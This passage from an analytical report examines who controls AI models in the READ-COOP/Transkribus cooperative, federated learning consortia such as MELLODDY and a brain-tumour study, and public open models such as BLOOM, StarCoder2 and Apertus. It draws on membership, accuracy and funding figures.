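102 × €62.50 + 125 × €250 ≈ €37,600 a year

READ-COOP then had 36 employees, or almost 21 full-time equivalents, so the fees could have paid for only a small part of the staff. Most of the money has to come from customers, whether or not they are members. Transkribus began charging for text recognition in October 2020 through credits that users spend on pages. It also sells subscriptions and takes on large transcription contracts. In early 2024, after growing fast, the cooperative slightly reduced its workforce, which cut staff costs from 85% of turnover to 70%.

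This arrangement has kept outside investors away, but it leaves the cooperative dependent on sales. Members get discounts, so they benefit from low prices as customers and from high income as owners. In October 2024, three of the five directors, including the chair, took no salary, so the unpaid labour that Perry and colleagues worry about extends to the board.

### Who trains and owns the models

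Both users and staff train models on Transkribus. A historian working on one clerk's letters can correct some of the automatic transcriptions and use them to train a model for the clerk's handwriting. Staff build larger general models from many people's transcriptions. The cooperative initially relied on recognition software from university partners in Rostock and Valencia. Since 2024 it has had its own software, which it adapted from a model called TrOCR and trained on about 180,000 additional pages of handwriting.

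One of the general models, Dutch Demeter I, was trained on 18 million words supplied by members, including Amsterdam's city archive and the Dutch national archive. It gets 4.9% of characters wrong on average, or about 100 on a page of 2,000 characters.

READ-COOP keeps the models on its own servers. Users can export their documents and transcriptions but not the weights of a model, even one they trained themselves. In October 2024 the platform offered 230 shared models, which other users could run only on the platform. Terras and colleagues defend this restriction by arguing that a large AI company could copy anything the cooperative published and use it to drive the cooperative out of business.

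The journal published the article with its peer reviews. One reviewer, Thibault Clérice, who declared that he helps develop a rival tool, did not approve it. He pointed out that READ-COOP, like OpenAI, improves a closed commercial product with its users' data. He also cited Teklia, a company in the same field that publishes its tools and weights. Terras replied that the comparison with OpenAI was misleading, because READ-COOP can't pay profits to investors and anyone can become a member and vote on how it develops the technology. This is a real difference for members but does little for other users.

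Clérice also raised a change in Transkribus's terms that affected control of trained models. Until 2024, users were "free to export the model files" of models they had trained. The clause then disappeared, apparently without notice to users, although Clérice believed the cooperative had never built the export function. Terras's published reply doesn't mention the clause, and the article doesn't report a members' vote on removing it. If members had no say, management settled the basic question of who may take a model away, even though the cooperative owns its models.

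Contributors can't easily trace their influence on READ-COOP's models. The cooperative deliberately prevents anyone from linking a model to particular training documents, partly for privacy and partly to avoid favouring well-known institutions. It names contributors only for some models that it built with their active collaboration. An archive that wanted to withdraw its influence from a general model would have difficulty because training is hard to undo, and it might not even be able to show which models were trained on its pages.

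The cooperative also measures the accuracy of what it sells. Clérice noted that Transkribus reports errors on validation data rather than on a separate test set. Developers use validation data to make choices during training, so the figures may be too favourable. Historians can usually check a transcription against the original page. Mistakes could matter more in a project to transcribe Nigerian healthcare records, for which READ-COOP received a grant from the Gates Foundation. A wrong digit in a recorded dose could harm a patient, who would be neither a member nor a user.

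### What members have changed

Members have several ways to influence READ-COOP between annual meetings. They can attend a monthly online meeting and talk to staff every day on a private message channel, where they suggest features and report faults. Staff interview members, build surveys from what they learn and show members mock-ups of new features before programming them.

According to Terras and colleagues, managers collected members' views on a new pricing system and the move from desktop software to a website. Members also helped design the logo. But Terras and colleagues don't show what management would have done without this advice. A company with good customer research might have made the same changes.

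They give no example of members voting on whether to train, release or withdraw a model. For Dutch Demeter, members supplied the data, which is closer to consent than to governance. READ-COOP therefore only partly escapes the limit that Perry and colleagues describe. Its members own the organisation that owns the models and could, in principle, instruct its board, but the published history shows their influence on the service around the models much more clearly than on the models themselves.

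Attendance at the annual meeting gives a better measure of how many members use their formal powers.

| Annual meeting | Attendance, in person or by proxy | Share of members | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 of 55 members | 62% | 82% |
| 2021 | 49 of 87 members | 56% | 69% |
| 2022 | 41 of 113 members | 36% | 54% |
| 2023 | 58 of 147 members | 39% | 51% |
| 2024 | 61 of 209 members | 29% | 36% |
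| 2025 | 75 of 255 members | 29% | 41% |

Terras and colleagues report an average meeting attendance of 42% and call the cooperative's success in engaging members exceptional. That average gives each year equal weight, so the small early meetings count as much as the later ones. Dividing total attendance by total membership gives 37%, and the two most recent meetings drew only 29%. Even that is far above the participation found in an older study they cite, in which at least 95% of members of British consumer cooperatives took no part in governance.

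Free-rider theory would predict this trend, since each member's vote matters less as the membership grows. The trend doesn't prove that members have lost influence, because the number attending more than doubled in five years, and people who are content with the service may see no reason to come. A contested vote would be better evidence than any attendance figure, but the article doesn't describe one. The chair and the managing director both finished their terms in May 2025, and nothing in the article suggests that members forced them out.

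READ-COOP's members also have unusually similar interests. In October 2024, universities, libraries and archives held 56% of the shares, and most of the other members also wanted to read old documents. This fits Hansmann's view that shared ownership works best among owners with similar interests, but it makes READ-COOP's experience a poor guide to how a cooperative with more varied members would fare.

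### A questionnaire among committed members

Terras and colleagues surveyed the members between 21 September and 21 October 2023. They sent an online questionnaire by email and on the members' message channel, and received 34 replies. Fifteen came from individual members, 13 from representatives of organisations and six from people who were both. The respondents made up 29% of the individual members and represented 21% of the organisations.

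When asked what a cooperative structure improves in a technology provider, 62% of respondents chose transparency, 59% trustworthiness and 50% responsibility. Only 26% chose efficiency and 21% effectiveness. Terras and colleagues infer that members value the cooperative more for its relationship with them than for making a better product. Membership made 94% feel "engaged", while 9% felt "ignored".

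The replies on motives were more mixed. When respondents explained in their own words why they had joined, 21% mentioned the discount, and the same share said they wanted to support the service's development. Only 9% mentioned influencing its direction. In a separate question about the benefits for institutions, 89% named cheaper credits. About a quarter complained about costs, and a similar share didn't know how the cooperative planned to reinvest its profits. One respondent thought that members' meetings sometimes seemed "a bit like a marketing event".

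The sample leans heavily towards enthusiasts. More than half of the respondents had joined in 2019 or 2020, and 69% had attended an annual meeting, although only 39% of members attended the 2023 meeting. Members who joined for the discount and never looked at the message channel were much less likely to reply. The results therefore give a reasonable account of what committed members like about READ-COOP, but a poor estimate of what members in general think.

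According to the article, seven of its nine authors were members of the cooperative's board. Of the other two, one was an ordinary member and the other a doctoral student whose funding involved Transkribus as an industry partner. None of the nine answered the questionnaire. They haven't released the replies, because some respondents would be identifiable, so outsiders can't check how they grouped the comments. But as insiders, they had access to minutes, accounts and staff records that an outsider might never have seen. The declining attendance figures come from those records and are some of the most credible evidence in the article, because they count against the authors' own case.

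Its evidence on safety is thinner. Terras and colleagues match the cooperative's activities to five general principles for AI. For the principle of avoiding harm, they cite only one respondent's wish to keep the project "free of corporate or other influences". Independence from companies may be valuable, but it differs from testing a model or repairing a fault.

Mannan, Pek and Papadimitropoulos (2025), in *The cooperative governance of Artificial Intelligence*, study the same cooperative from outside, using archives, public communications and published research. They treat its text-recognition models as a shared cultural resource and apply Ostrom's eight principles to suggest how Transkribus, and future cooperatives that run AI, should govern such models. They are independent, so they are less likely to flatter the cooperative, but the public communications they use come largely from the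 cooperative itself. Their proposals for better rules also can't show whether the present ones have worked. Neither this chapter nor the questionnaire, which is biased evidence about members' experience, measures whether cooperative ownership made the models safer.

### A cooperative data centre that gave up its form

READ-COOP is young and has not yet had to choose between staying a cooperative and paying for much more expensive equipment. GAD eG, a German cooperative that ran data centres for a network of cooperative banks, did face that pressure. It operated from 1963 to 2015 and grew by acquiring other businesses, according to the Platform Cooperativism Consortium's *The Promise and Perils of Cooperative Data Centers*. It then merged with a competitor, Fiducia IT AG, and ceased to be a cooperative.

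The geographer Heineberg describes "massive" pressure to save costs as a main reason for the merger talks between GAD and Fiducia. Germany's competition authority approved the plan in May 2012, but the two sides broke off negotiations that July. They resumed at the end of 2013, and both supervisory boards backed the merger unanimously in October 2014. Fiducia's shareholders and GAD's general assembly then approved it. GAD's members had thus voted to end their own cooperative, which became part of a new stock corporation in 2015.

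In *Cooperative Data Centers*, Merk (2026) infers from the case that members will build a data centre together when it saves them money, spreads risk, brings legal or financial advantages and rests on a culture of trust. But as costs rise and competitors merge, they come under pressure to demutualise, or turn their member-owned organisation into a conventional company. Merk concludes that cooperative AI infrastructure can work only with stable finance, concrete benefits for members and governance that survives growth. The aim of the research plan was to show that such data centres were economically viable and could grow, so this more guarded conclusion probably does not reflect a bias against cooperatives.

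GAD, a cooperative that handled banking data and didn't train AI models, lasted 52 years, a long time for any computing business. Its members approved a merger once the savings seemed large enough. Their decision is relevant to the claim by Terras and colleagues that READ-COOP couldn't become a conventional business or accept a buyer because every co-owner would have to agree. Members who value a service mainly for its price may give up ownership if a company can offer the same service for less.

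### Specialised tools and large models

Terras and colleagues conclude that cooperatives suit focused tools with a clear community of users, especially where public grants have already paid for the research. They accept that READ-COOP may be an outlier. By their figures, OpenAI raised $17.9 billion between 2015 and 2024, roughly 1,700 times the €10.6 million in grants that funded Transkribus (ignoring the exchange rate).

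Trebor Scholz, a leading advocate of platform cooperatives, reviewed the article and was more sceptical about copying READ-COOP. He called it a success but also "an aberration", because few cooperatives start with such a large grant and a university behind them. He suggested that very large cooperatives, particularly banks with billions in revenue, might have more potential, though he said many of them are cooperatives in name only.

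Scholz argues that cooperatives don't have to leave large-scale AI to companies. In *Cooperative AI?*, Scholz and Tortorici concede that small cooperatives can't afford the computing, research and skilled staff it requires. They want cooperatives to form federations that share equipment, and governments to provide grants and contracts. They also favour community data centres, open-source AI and hybrid ownership, in which a city might hold a stake without gaining control. In a passage quoted in Hypha's *The Other AI*, Scholz calls this combination a "Solidarity Stack". It includes small language models rather than rivals to the largest ones.

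The reply is to consider what many cooperatives could fund together with the state, rather than what one can fund alone. *Socialist Co-Ops Against Silicon Valley Empires* (Tortorici and Scholz, 2026) bases its case for this partly on the size of the cooperative sector, which has more than a billion member-owners and trillions of dollars in annual turnover worldwide. But that money belongs to farmers, shoppers and bank customers who joined for other reasons, and their boards would have to persuade them to spend it on AI.

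Early attempts to unite cooperatives have been discouraging. Felix Weth, an entrepreneur who planned an AI cooperative under EU law with members from around the world, said in Co-op News' *Platform co-op looks to show a better way forward on AI* that he was "a little shocked" by how hard it was to find common ground. Some specialised technology cooperatives responded well, but he was disappointed by the lack of attention at an international research conference. The Living Library's *5 Ways Cooperatives Can Shape the Future of AI* counts only a handful of AI cooperatives. Most are large agricultural cooperatives that use AI in their daily operations, which they can do without training a large model.

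Scholz's reply is strongest on public money and open-source models. The EU paid for the riskiest stage of Transkribus, and READ-COOP later adapted an existing model. Other cooperatives could do the same at modest cost. However, someone else would already have chosen the original model's training data and much of its behaviour, so members would control only the later steps. A federation that wanted control from the beginning would have to pay for the expensive initial training, and a government that paid most of that cost might not accept a non-controlling stake.

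A small specialised market may not protect cooperatives for long. Terras and colleagues already see a challenge to Transkribus from general-purpose language models that can read handwriting, although they judged those models less suitable for historical documents at scale. If the general models catch up, READ-COOP will have to compete on price, privacy or its members' loyalty.

### What a few survivors can prove

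Transkribus shows that a cooperative can train and run its own AI models for years, but it is much weaker evidence that cooperative ownership caused its success. It was the first platform to let people recognise handwriting without managing their own AI software, and Clérice argues that this early lead attracted users, who made the service more useful to others. Users also couldn't take their trained models elsewhere. An ordinary company with the same grants and early lead might have done equally well.

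Terras and colleagues cite figures according to which 80.4% of cooperatives survive their first five years, compared with 44.1% of companies in general. Even if those rates applied to AI, one survivor would tell us little:

0.804 / 0.441 ≈ 1.8

READ-COOP would be only about 1.8 times as likely to survive if it faced the cooperatives' survival rate as it would be if it faced the companies' rate. The count leaves out cooperatives that never got beyond planning or that closed before anyone studied them.

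A closer comparison for Transkribus is tranSkriptorium, a competing business formed by some of READ's original partners. The two share much of their scientific background but have different founding structures, so researchers could compare their prices, error rates, treatment of users' data and how quickly each repairs faults. Terras and colleagues agree that competing platforms are worth studying, but have left this for later work.

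## Case histories of federated learning consortia

READ-COOP's users upload their documents to the cooperative's servers. Many hospitals and drug companies can't or won't hand over their records like this, so some have used federated learning instead. Keeping data local doesn't by itself give participants any control of the model, as Google's phone keyboard shows.

Three consortia are documented well enough to compare. MELLODDY was a project of ten drug companies, the Federated Tumor Segmentation study trained a model to outline brain tumours, and the Cancer AI Alliance links four American cancer centres.

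| Question | MELLODDY (2019–2022) | Tumour study (published 2022) | Cancer AI Alliance (since 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the coordinator? | Owkin, a French AI company, with code that the drug companies reviewed | The University of Pennsylvania | Fred Hutch Cancer Center is the coordinating centre |
| Who chose the model's purpose? | The consortium set the general aim; each company chose its own predictions | The organisers, led by Pennsylvania | The researchers who lead each project |
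| Who received the final weights? | All ten companies got the shared part; each kept its private part | Anyone, because the researchers published them | No final weights by March 2026; participating centres receive each merged version |
| Who tested the model at each site? | Each company, on data it had held back | Each hospital, on a fifth of its patients | Each centre, on about 30% of its data |
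| What remained when the funding ended? | Open-source software and the companies' copies of the models | Published weights and a network of hospitals that later tested other models | The alliance is still running |

### Ten competitors and a common trunk

The drug companies in MELLODDY included AstraZeneca, Bayer, GSK and Novartis. Johnson & Johnson lists seven other partners, among them Owkin, two universities and the chip maker NVIDIA. The EU and the drug industry provided €18 million, according to Tech.eu's *EU-backed healthcare project rolls out platform for federated learning in drug discovery* (2022).

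The companies wanted to predict how a molecule would behave in laboratory tests, such as whether it would be toxic. Together they held results for about 20 million compounds from more than 40,000 tests, but each company treated its results as trade secrets. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (Oldenhof, Ács et al., 2022) describes how the project split each company's model in two. All ten companies jointly trained a "common trunk", which turned a molecule's structure into features. Each company also had a "private head", which used those features to predict the results of that company's tests and whose weights never left the company. The companies didn't have to agree on what to predict or disclose it to one another, so they largely avoided Hansmann's problem of owners who want different things.

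Owkin ran the server that merged the updates to the trunk, but encryption stopped it from reading either the updates or the result. The companies also had power over the software. An outside firm, Cirosec, audited the platform's security, experts from each company examined the findings and the code, and every partner signed off. After that, at least three drug companies had to review each change before it took effect. A shared ledger recorded the platform's operations. Pistoia Alliance's *Project MELLODDY webinar Q&A* explains that the ledger removed the need to trust a central operator, who could have altered the record.

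The companies therefore had real control over their coordinator, but they used it to prevent leaks. The risk analysis that Oldenhof and colleagues describe covers the theft or manipulation of confidential information, but not a faulty trunk that makes all ten companies worse at recognising toxic molecules. Such a fault would be less dangerous than one in a hospital's model, because a possible drug still has to pass many laboratory and clinical tests. A hospital consortium that copied MELLODDY's reviews would also need someone to check whether its model was safe for patients.

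Secrecy also made it harder for companies to leave. The encryption hid which company had used a particular molecule, but only if the same companies took part in every round. If one dropped out during training, a rival could test the trunk from before and after its departure and work out which molecules it had used. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest that contracts could allow companies to join or leave only in groups. A dissatisfied company would then have to persuade others to leave with it, which would weaken its bargaining position.

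### What each company gained

The typical shared model was 4% better than a company's own model at classifying molecules as active or inactive, and 2% better at estimating the strength of their effects. The range of new molecules for which it could make confident predictions grew by 10%. The first two figures measure how much of the distance to a perfect score the shared training covered:

gain = (shared score − own score) / (perfect score − own score)

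According to the review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, the companies' own classification models scored between 0.6 and 0.8 out of 1. A model that started at 0.70 would gain 4% of the remaining 0.30 and reach about 0.71. The review calls the improvements modest, though it gives the third figure as 12%.

Each company measured these gains on data it had kept out of training. But the companies trained the final versions on all their data, which left none for testing, so those versions have no test scores of their own. Oldenhof and colleagues reasonably assume that the final versions are better than the tested ones because they learned from more data.

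The companies that contributed less data to MELLODDY gained more from it. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* (Amsen, 2026) quotes Andrew Buchanan, a former AstraZeneca scientist: "If you put a lot of data in, you didn't get much out." MELLODDY's merging rule counted every data point equally, so the companies with the most data had the most influence over the trunk, but they apparently gained the least from it. They would have found it hard to prove how much they deserved, because the encryption that hid their updates also hid the value of each company's contribution.

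When the project ended, all ten companies planned to use the models in their own research. CORDIS's *MachinE Learning Ledger Orchestration for Drug DiscoverY*, the project's report to the EU, lists software the partners had made open source. It also mentions plans for a paid service and a follow-on project in 2023, but names nobody to maintain the trunk or warn the other companies if one finds a fault.

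### Brain scans from 71 sites

Glioblastoma is an aggressive brain tumour that affects about three people in 100,000, so no single hospital sees enough patients to train a reliable model. *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid et al., 2022) describes how hospitals on six continents trained a shared model to outline these tumours on MRI scans. The outlines help doctors plan surgery and radiotherapy.

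*OpenFL* notes that the University of Pennsylvania led the project. The university also ran the server, which used federated averaging. The organisers took the task and the rules for labelling tumours from an existing public competition, then gave the hospitals software, detailed instructions and training sessions. Pati and colleagues use "governance" to mean defining the problem precisely and coordinating the hospitals so that they comply with the definition and with security and technical requirements. This is closer to project management than to shared control. Pati and colleagues surveyed the hospitals afterwards and report, for example, that 96% considered the documentation on preparing data essential, but they do not report whether the hospitals had wanted a say in the decisions.

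The study's headline figures are 71 sites and 6,314 patients, but not all of them helped to train the model in the same way:

- Sixteen sites had already published scans of 231 patients, which the researchers used to train a starting model and later included in the federated training.
- Forty-nine sites with 5,493 patients trained the shared model and held back a fifth of their patients for testing.
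- Six sites with 590 patients only tested it.

Not all of the data stayed local, because the researchers collected the scans of 332 test patients in one place to make testing easier.

The researchers measured how well the model's outline of a tumour matched an expert's:

score = 2 × overlap / (volume of model's outline + volume of expert's outline)

A perfect match scores 1. The table shows how much the final model improved on the starting model.

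| Part of the tumour | Starting model's score | Gain on held-back patients | Gain at the six other sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actively growing part | 0.63 | 27% | 15% |
| Core, which surgeons target | 0.62 | 33% | 27% |
| Whole tumour, for radiotherapy | 0.75 | 16% | 16% |

The paper's abstract gives the gain for the whole tumour as 23%, not 16%. For the tumour core, a gain of 33% raises the score from 0.62 to about 0.82. By MELLODDY's measure, this closes roughly 54% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 4% for the drug companies. But the tumour study had an easier comparison, because its starting model was trained on only 231 patients, while each drug company compared the shared model with one trained on decades of its own results.

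More data did not always help. An earlier version of the model, built with 2,471 patients, performed about as well on the centrally held test scans as the final one. A combination of four models that the largest hospitals had trained separately, using about a third of the total data, also matched it closely. Pati and colleagues conclude that even large hospitals can benefit from collaboration. Their results also suggest that four large hospitals could have done nearly as well without the others, although all four began with the public starting model. As in MELLODDY, the members with the most data may have needed the consortium least.

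### The bad labels at Site 48

One hospital in the tumour study, Site 48, trained on scans with faulty labels. Its scores were well below the average, but the researchers found the problem only after training had finished. They had been checking scores by hand, and the errors at a site with 46 patients barely affected the overall result. They believe the faulty labels did little harm to the shared model, though they don't know how much better it would have been without them.

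Every hospital tested the model in every round, which produced warning signs, but the project had no reliable way to make anyone act on them. Pati and colleagues recommend automatic alerts to the hospital or the "governor" when a score is unusually low. This would be a small step towards making someone responsible for safety, if whoever receives the alert also has a duty to investigate.

As in Malkani's heart-disease network, a problem at one hospital was not visible in the overall average. Bad labels caused it here, but a low local score can also mean that a model works badly for that hospital's patients.

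### A different leader for each cancer model

The Cancer AI Alliance consists of Fred Hutch in Seattle, Dana-Farber in Boston, Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and Johns Hopkins in Baltimore. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Johns Hopkins Joins Cancer AI Alliance* (2024) says that Fred Hutch led the alliance's formation and initial funding and would serve as its coordinating centre. Seven technology organisations, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, provide money and technical support, according to Dana-Farber. The alliance launched its training platform in October 2025 with eight projects and data from more than a million patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer AI Alliance debuts cancer research platform* reports plans for dozens more projects within a year.

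Researchers at different centres lead different projects. Fred Hutch (2026) describes one led by Clemens Grassberger, which aims to predict which patients need early radiotherapy for cancer that has spread to their bones. His team first tests models on Fred Hutch's own data to choose a design. The other centres then train the model on about 70% of their data, and a central server merges the results. Once the model predicts well on data it has seen, each centre tests it on the remaining 30%.

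This arrangement lets several centres choose a purpose without all four having to vote on every model, which may suit research better than a committee would. But the team that designed a model still largely controls it. Fred Hutch's account mentions approval by ethics boards, but not how another centre could block a release or who would own the final weights.

As of March 2026, the alliance had no accuracy results for a jointly trained model. Grassberger hoped then to have his running within a few months, but he said he remained cautious because he had seen many approaches fail over the previous 15 years. Fred Hutch's chief data officer, Jeff Leek, is more optimistic in Healthcare Innovation's *CAIA Launches Scalable Federated Learning Platform to Accelerate Cancer Research*, where he predicts that the alliance's platform will speed up discoveries by as much as ten times.

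The centres have at least shown that they can analyse their data together. In October 2025 they presented a chart comparing survival on two lung-cancer drugs. An AI tool called Asta DataVoyager had produced it from all four centres' records. Two Fred Hutch researchers planned to repeat the tool's lung-cancer analyses themselves, which is a sensible way to check its answers. However, the chart describes existing records, so it is not evidence that a shared model can make accurate predictions about new patients.

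### Drug companies after MELLODDY

Amsen describes three newer federated projects in the drug industry that distribute control differently. In TuneLab, Eli Lilly gives other companies access to some of its models, such as those that predict how the body will absorb a drug. In return, the companies let Lilly train the models on their data without handing the data over. Lilly interviews applicants, and by April 2026 it had accepted only about 50 of more than 600. In a second project, a pilot called FAITE, five companies are testing whether they can train models together for biologic drugs such as antibodies.

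In the third, the AI Structural Biology Network, member companies plan to train OpenFold3, an open-source model that predicts the shape of a protein with a small molecule attached. Mohammed AlQuraishi, whose team at Columbia University developed OpenFold, expects the companies' data to be especially useful because they cover drugs and drug-like compounds. The members would keep their data private, but anyone could benefit from the improved model, including rivals that contributed nothing. The network may therefore face the free-rider problem that MELLODDY avoided by giving the trunk only to its members.

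OpenFold's developers chose the model's basic purpose before this training. Amsen doesn't name the network's coordinator or say who will test the model at each company, and she reports no results from the joint training, so it is too early to tell whether the companies will control the model or only supply data for it.

Some people in the industry doubt that federated learning is the best way forward. Ola Engkvist, who worked on MELLODDY at AstraZeneca, suggests to Amsen that companies might do better to generate new data together and publish them. BioCentury's *Federated learning tests its limits in drug discovery* (2026) argues that federated learning can connect scattered data but can't replace experiments that nobody has done. With open data, any company with enough computing power could train its own model, so it would matter less who runs a coordinator.

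### Local data without shared control

TuneLab and MELLODDY use the same basic technique in the same industry, and companies keep their own data in both. But MELLODDY's members had to approve the coordinator's code, while Lilly decides who may join TuneLab and offers models it developed itself. A dissatisfied TuneLab participant can presumably leave, but that gives it no more control than a customer of an ordinary company has.

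By Bovens's definition, Owkin was accountable to the drug companies for at least part of its work, because they could question its code and refuse to approve it. The hospitals in the tumour study could also examine the source code, and their security officers interviewed the organisers before connecting. But Pati and colleagues describe no body through which the hospitals could jointly question Pennsylvania's decisions about the model or replace it as coordinator. None of the published accounts of these projects describes such a role for patients.

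Higher accuracy shows that the training worked, but not that anyone had to explain a decision or would face consequences for a bad one. The tumour study reported much larger gains than MELLODDY, although its members had less control over the coordinator. A company with sole control could have achieved the same gains with the same data.

### Consortium or in-house control

Barbereau, Delgado Fernandez and Potenciano Menci (2025), in *The governance of federated learning*, propose a framework for deciding what kind of organisation should run the coordinator. They drew on a workshop and discussions with a total of 15 experts from health, finance and energy. Their framework has three steps:

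1. Consider whether the participants normally cooperate or compete over data.
2. Choose between a central server and a network in which participants exchange updates directly.
3. Decide whether one party or several will own the trained model.

Under the framework, cooperation and shared ownership lead to a consortium, while competition and sole ownership lead to in-house control by one organisation. Barbereau and colleagues apply it to four existing projects: three healthcare consortia, including the tumour study, and Google's phone keyboard.

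The Cancer AI Alliance fits the recommendation for cooperative settings reasonably well. The recommendation for competitive settings has weaker support, because its only example is Google's keyboard, and phone owners aren't Google's competitors. MELLODDY, which isn't among the four projects, is a direct counterexample, because ten rival drug companies formed a consortium and used encryption and code reviews to protect themselves from one another. TuneLab fits the framework better. Since drug companies have used both forms, competition alone can't determine which one a project should take.

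Barbereau and colleagues also classify the tumour study as decentralised, although every update passed through Pennsylvania's server. In their framework, decentralised training has no central party, so the label obscures the role of the study's most powerful participant. Their claim that consortia share decisions more equitably is also hard to reconcile with a study in which the organisers defined the task and the hospitals followed instructions.

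Two of their other observations are better supported. They note that whoever starts a federated project usually ends up in control, which fits Pennsylvania and Lilly, and to some extent Fred Hutch. They also expect each new participant to add less accuracy than the one before, so early members may feel they deserve a larger reward. The tumour study's results support the prediction about accuracy, since more than doubling the number of patients brought no clear improvement on the central test scans. It would help a consortium to agree on rewards before its members learn how little the latest arrivals have added.

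### From published model to clinical use

Barbereau and colleagues looked for examples that had moved beyond prototypes and small pilots into active use. They note that few exist. Only three of the four they chose involve separate organisations working together, and all three are in healthcare. Because the study selected cases rather than counting all of them, it can't be used to estimate the percentage of federated projects that reach patients, but it suggests that mature consortia were still rare in 2025.

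Even these examples may overstate clinical use. Barbereau and colleagues rate the tumour study nine out of nine for technological readiness, based on the available documentation. Pati and colleagues call their published models "clinically deployable", but they tested the models on existing scans and did not measure whether patients fared better when doctors used them.

In 2022 the organisers of the tumour study used its network of hospitals to test 41 models from outside teams. They sent the models to the hospitals so that the scans could stay where they were. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models did well on average across 32 institutions, but failed in some cases, and that accuracy dropped at certain sites. Zenk and colleagues conclude that current models may not be reliable enough for widespread use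 unless each institution adapts them.

This testing network may be the tumour study's most useful contribution to safety. It gives a model many reviewers with different patients and equipment, an approach that the earlier calculation for ten reviewers supports. But the network's hospitals can't withdraw a model that others have already downloaded. A clinic that wants to use the published tumour model would have to test it on its own patients first, and again whenever its scanners or patients change.

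## Case histories of publicly funded open models

The organisers of the brain-tumour study published their finished model, so any clinic could download it. Several publicly funded projects do the same with general language models, and the most open ones also release the training data, the code and copies of the weights from different stages of training. Outsiders can learn far more about these models than MELLODDY's ten companies learned about one another's data, but this access doesn't give them a say in decisions about the models.

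### BigScience and BigCode

BigScience, which built the BLOOM models, ran as a research workshop from 2021 to 2022. The AI company Hugging Face coordinated more than 1,000 researchers, most of them volunteers, and French public research bodies gave them time on the Jean Zay supercomputer. Participants joined working groups on topics such as data, model design and evaluation. The groups generally tried to decide by consensus, using the project's ethical charter as a common reference. BigScience released the largest BLOOM model, which covers 46 human languages, in July 2022.

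BigCode, which Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow started later that year, had a clearer procedure for disputes. If a working group couldn't agree, its leader tried to settle the matter, and a steering committee run by the two companies could break a tie as a last resort. Volunteers shaped many decisions, but the companies kept final authority. The companies also paid for most of the work, so BigCode is a precedent for open organisation rather than public funding.

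BigCode built a tool that let programmers enter their GitHub username, see which of their projects were in its training dataset, The Stack, and ask for them to be removed. Before training its StarCoder2 model, BigCode removed 1,561 projects belonging to 91 people and organisations. Millions of programmers share code on GitHub, so either few objected or few had heard of the tool. Removals applied to later versions of the dataset but did not change models already trained on the code.

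### Two universities and a supercomputing centre

Apertus is a fully open language model from ETH Zurich, EPFL in Lausanne, and ETH Zurich's Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). The first release, in September 2025, came in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The team trained both on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, from 1,811 languages, using up to 4,096 processors at once (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025).

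A Scientific Steering Committee appoints the scientific leads, allocates resources and sets the strategy, according to the Swiss AI Initiative, the research programme behind the model. ETH Zurich and EPFL have equal voting power on the committee, and CSCS sends an observer.

CSCS (2026) names Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut of EPFL and Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich as the three leaders of Apertus. Jaggi and Bosselut also sit on the steering committee, which appoints the project's leaders and decides what resources the project gets. They may step aside when the committee discusses Apertus, but the separation between the project's leaders and the committee is still weaker than that between MIDATA's board and its ethics council.

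Apertus had 12 named advisers for its first release. Ten came from ETH Zurich, EPFL or CSCS, the institutions that developed it, and two came from the law firm Vischer. This group was well suited to building a model that works and complies with the law, but it included no one from a publisher whose texts the model might be trained on or a public office that might use it. Researchers from ETH Zurich and EPFL also fill the supervisory and management bodies of the Swiss National AI Institute, which runs the initiative, according to ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*.

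Almost all the resources are public. EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* puts the starting investment at more than 10 million GPU hours and 20 million Swiss francs from the ETH Domain, the group of federal universities and research institutes. A GPU hour is one hour's work by one specialised processor. The processors are part of Alps, the CSCS supercomputer in Lugano.

Other researchers apply for time on the same machine through calls for projects, and the third call distributed 8.5 million GPU hours, according to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*. Apertus already uses a significant share of the public computing available. Its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, acknowledges some debate about this in Ibrahim (2026), *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* A medical research group that received fewer hours because of Apertus could reasonably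 ask how the committee handled its members' conflict of interest.

### Opting out of Apertus

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated programs which pages to leave alone. Many owners added blocks against AI developers only after those developers had copied their pages. The Apertus team applied the blocks in force in January 2025 to older copies of the web as well. For example, if a newspaper blocked AI programs in 2024, the team also left out articles copied from its site in 2018.

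This protects owners who never knew that anyone was collecting their pages, without requiring them to contact the developers. But whoever runs the website controls the file, so a person who posted on a forum years ago can't use it to remove their posts. BigCode, by contrast, let individual programmers withdraw their own projects. Timing was also a limit, since a publisher that added a block in February 2025 missed the cut-off for the first version.

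As a further precaution against copying, the team trained the model with the Goldfish objective, which skips some tokens so that the model is never trained to reproduce a whole passage. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that this strongly suppressed word-for-word recall, even of passages that appeared 128 times in the training data.

Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which built a model on top of Apertus, told Ibrahim that truly open developers can't use some data and that this affects performance. The Apertus developers thus gave up some quality to respect website owners' wishes. This was a decision about values, similar to those in the Swiss AI Charter, which the developers used to shape the model's answers. It's defensible, but users who would have preferred a more capable model had no vote on it.

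### Apertus after one year

Ibrahim puts the first year's downloads at more than four million. Downloads are a poor measure of use because one organisation can download a model many times, often automatically. Lavrovsky knows of at least 70 deployments outside the project, or about one for every 57,000 downloads, and more than 100 derivative models.

He can count only the users who make themselves known, because the licence doesn't require anyone to register. The real number of deployments is probably higher. For the same reason, if the developers found a dangerous fault, they could contact the users they know and publish a warning, but they couldn't be sure of reaching everyone else.

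The canton of Ticino runs its own translation service on Apertus, so officials can translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider. Ibrahim reports that the canton's migration office benefits most. The Basel news outlet Bajour uses the model to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have changed their positions. AI Singapore adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, and EPFL researchers made it one of the foundations of MeditronFO, a framework for building medical models.

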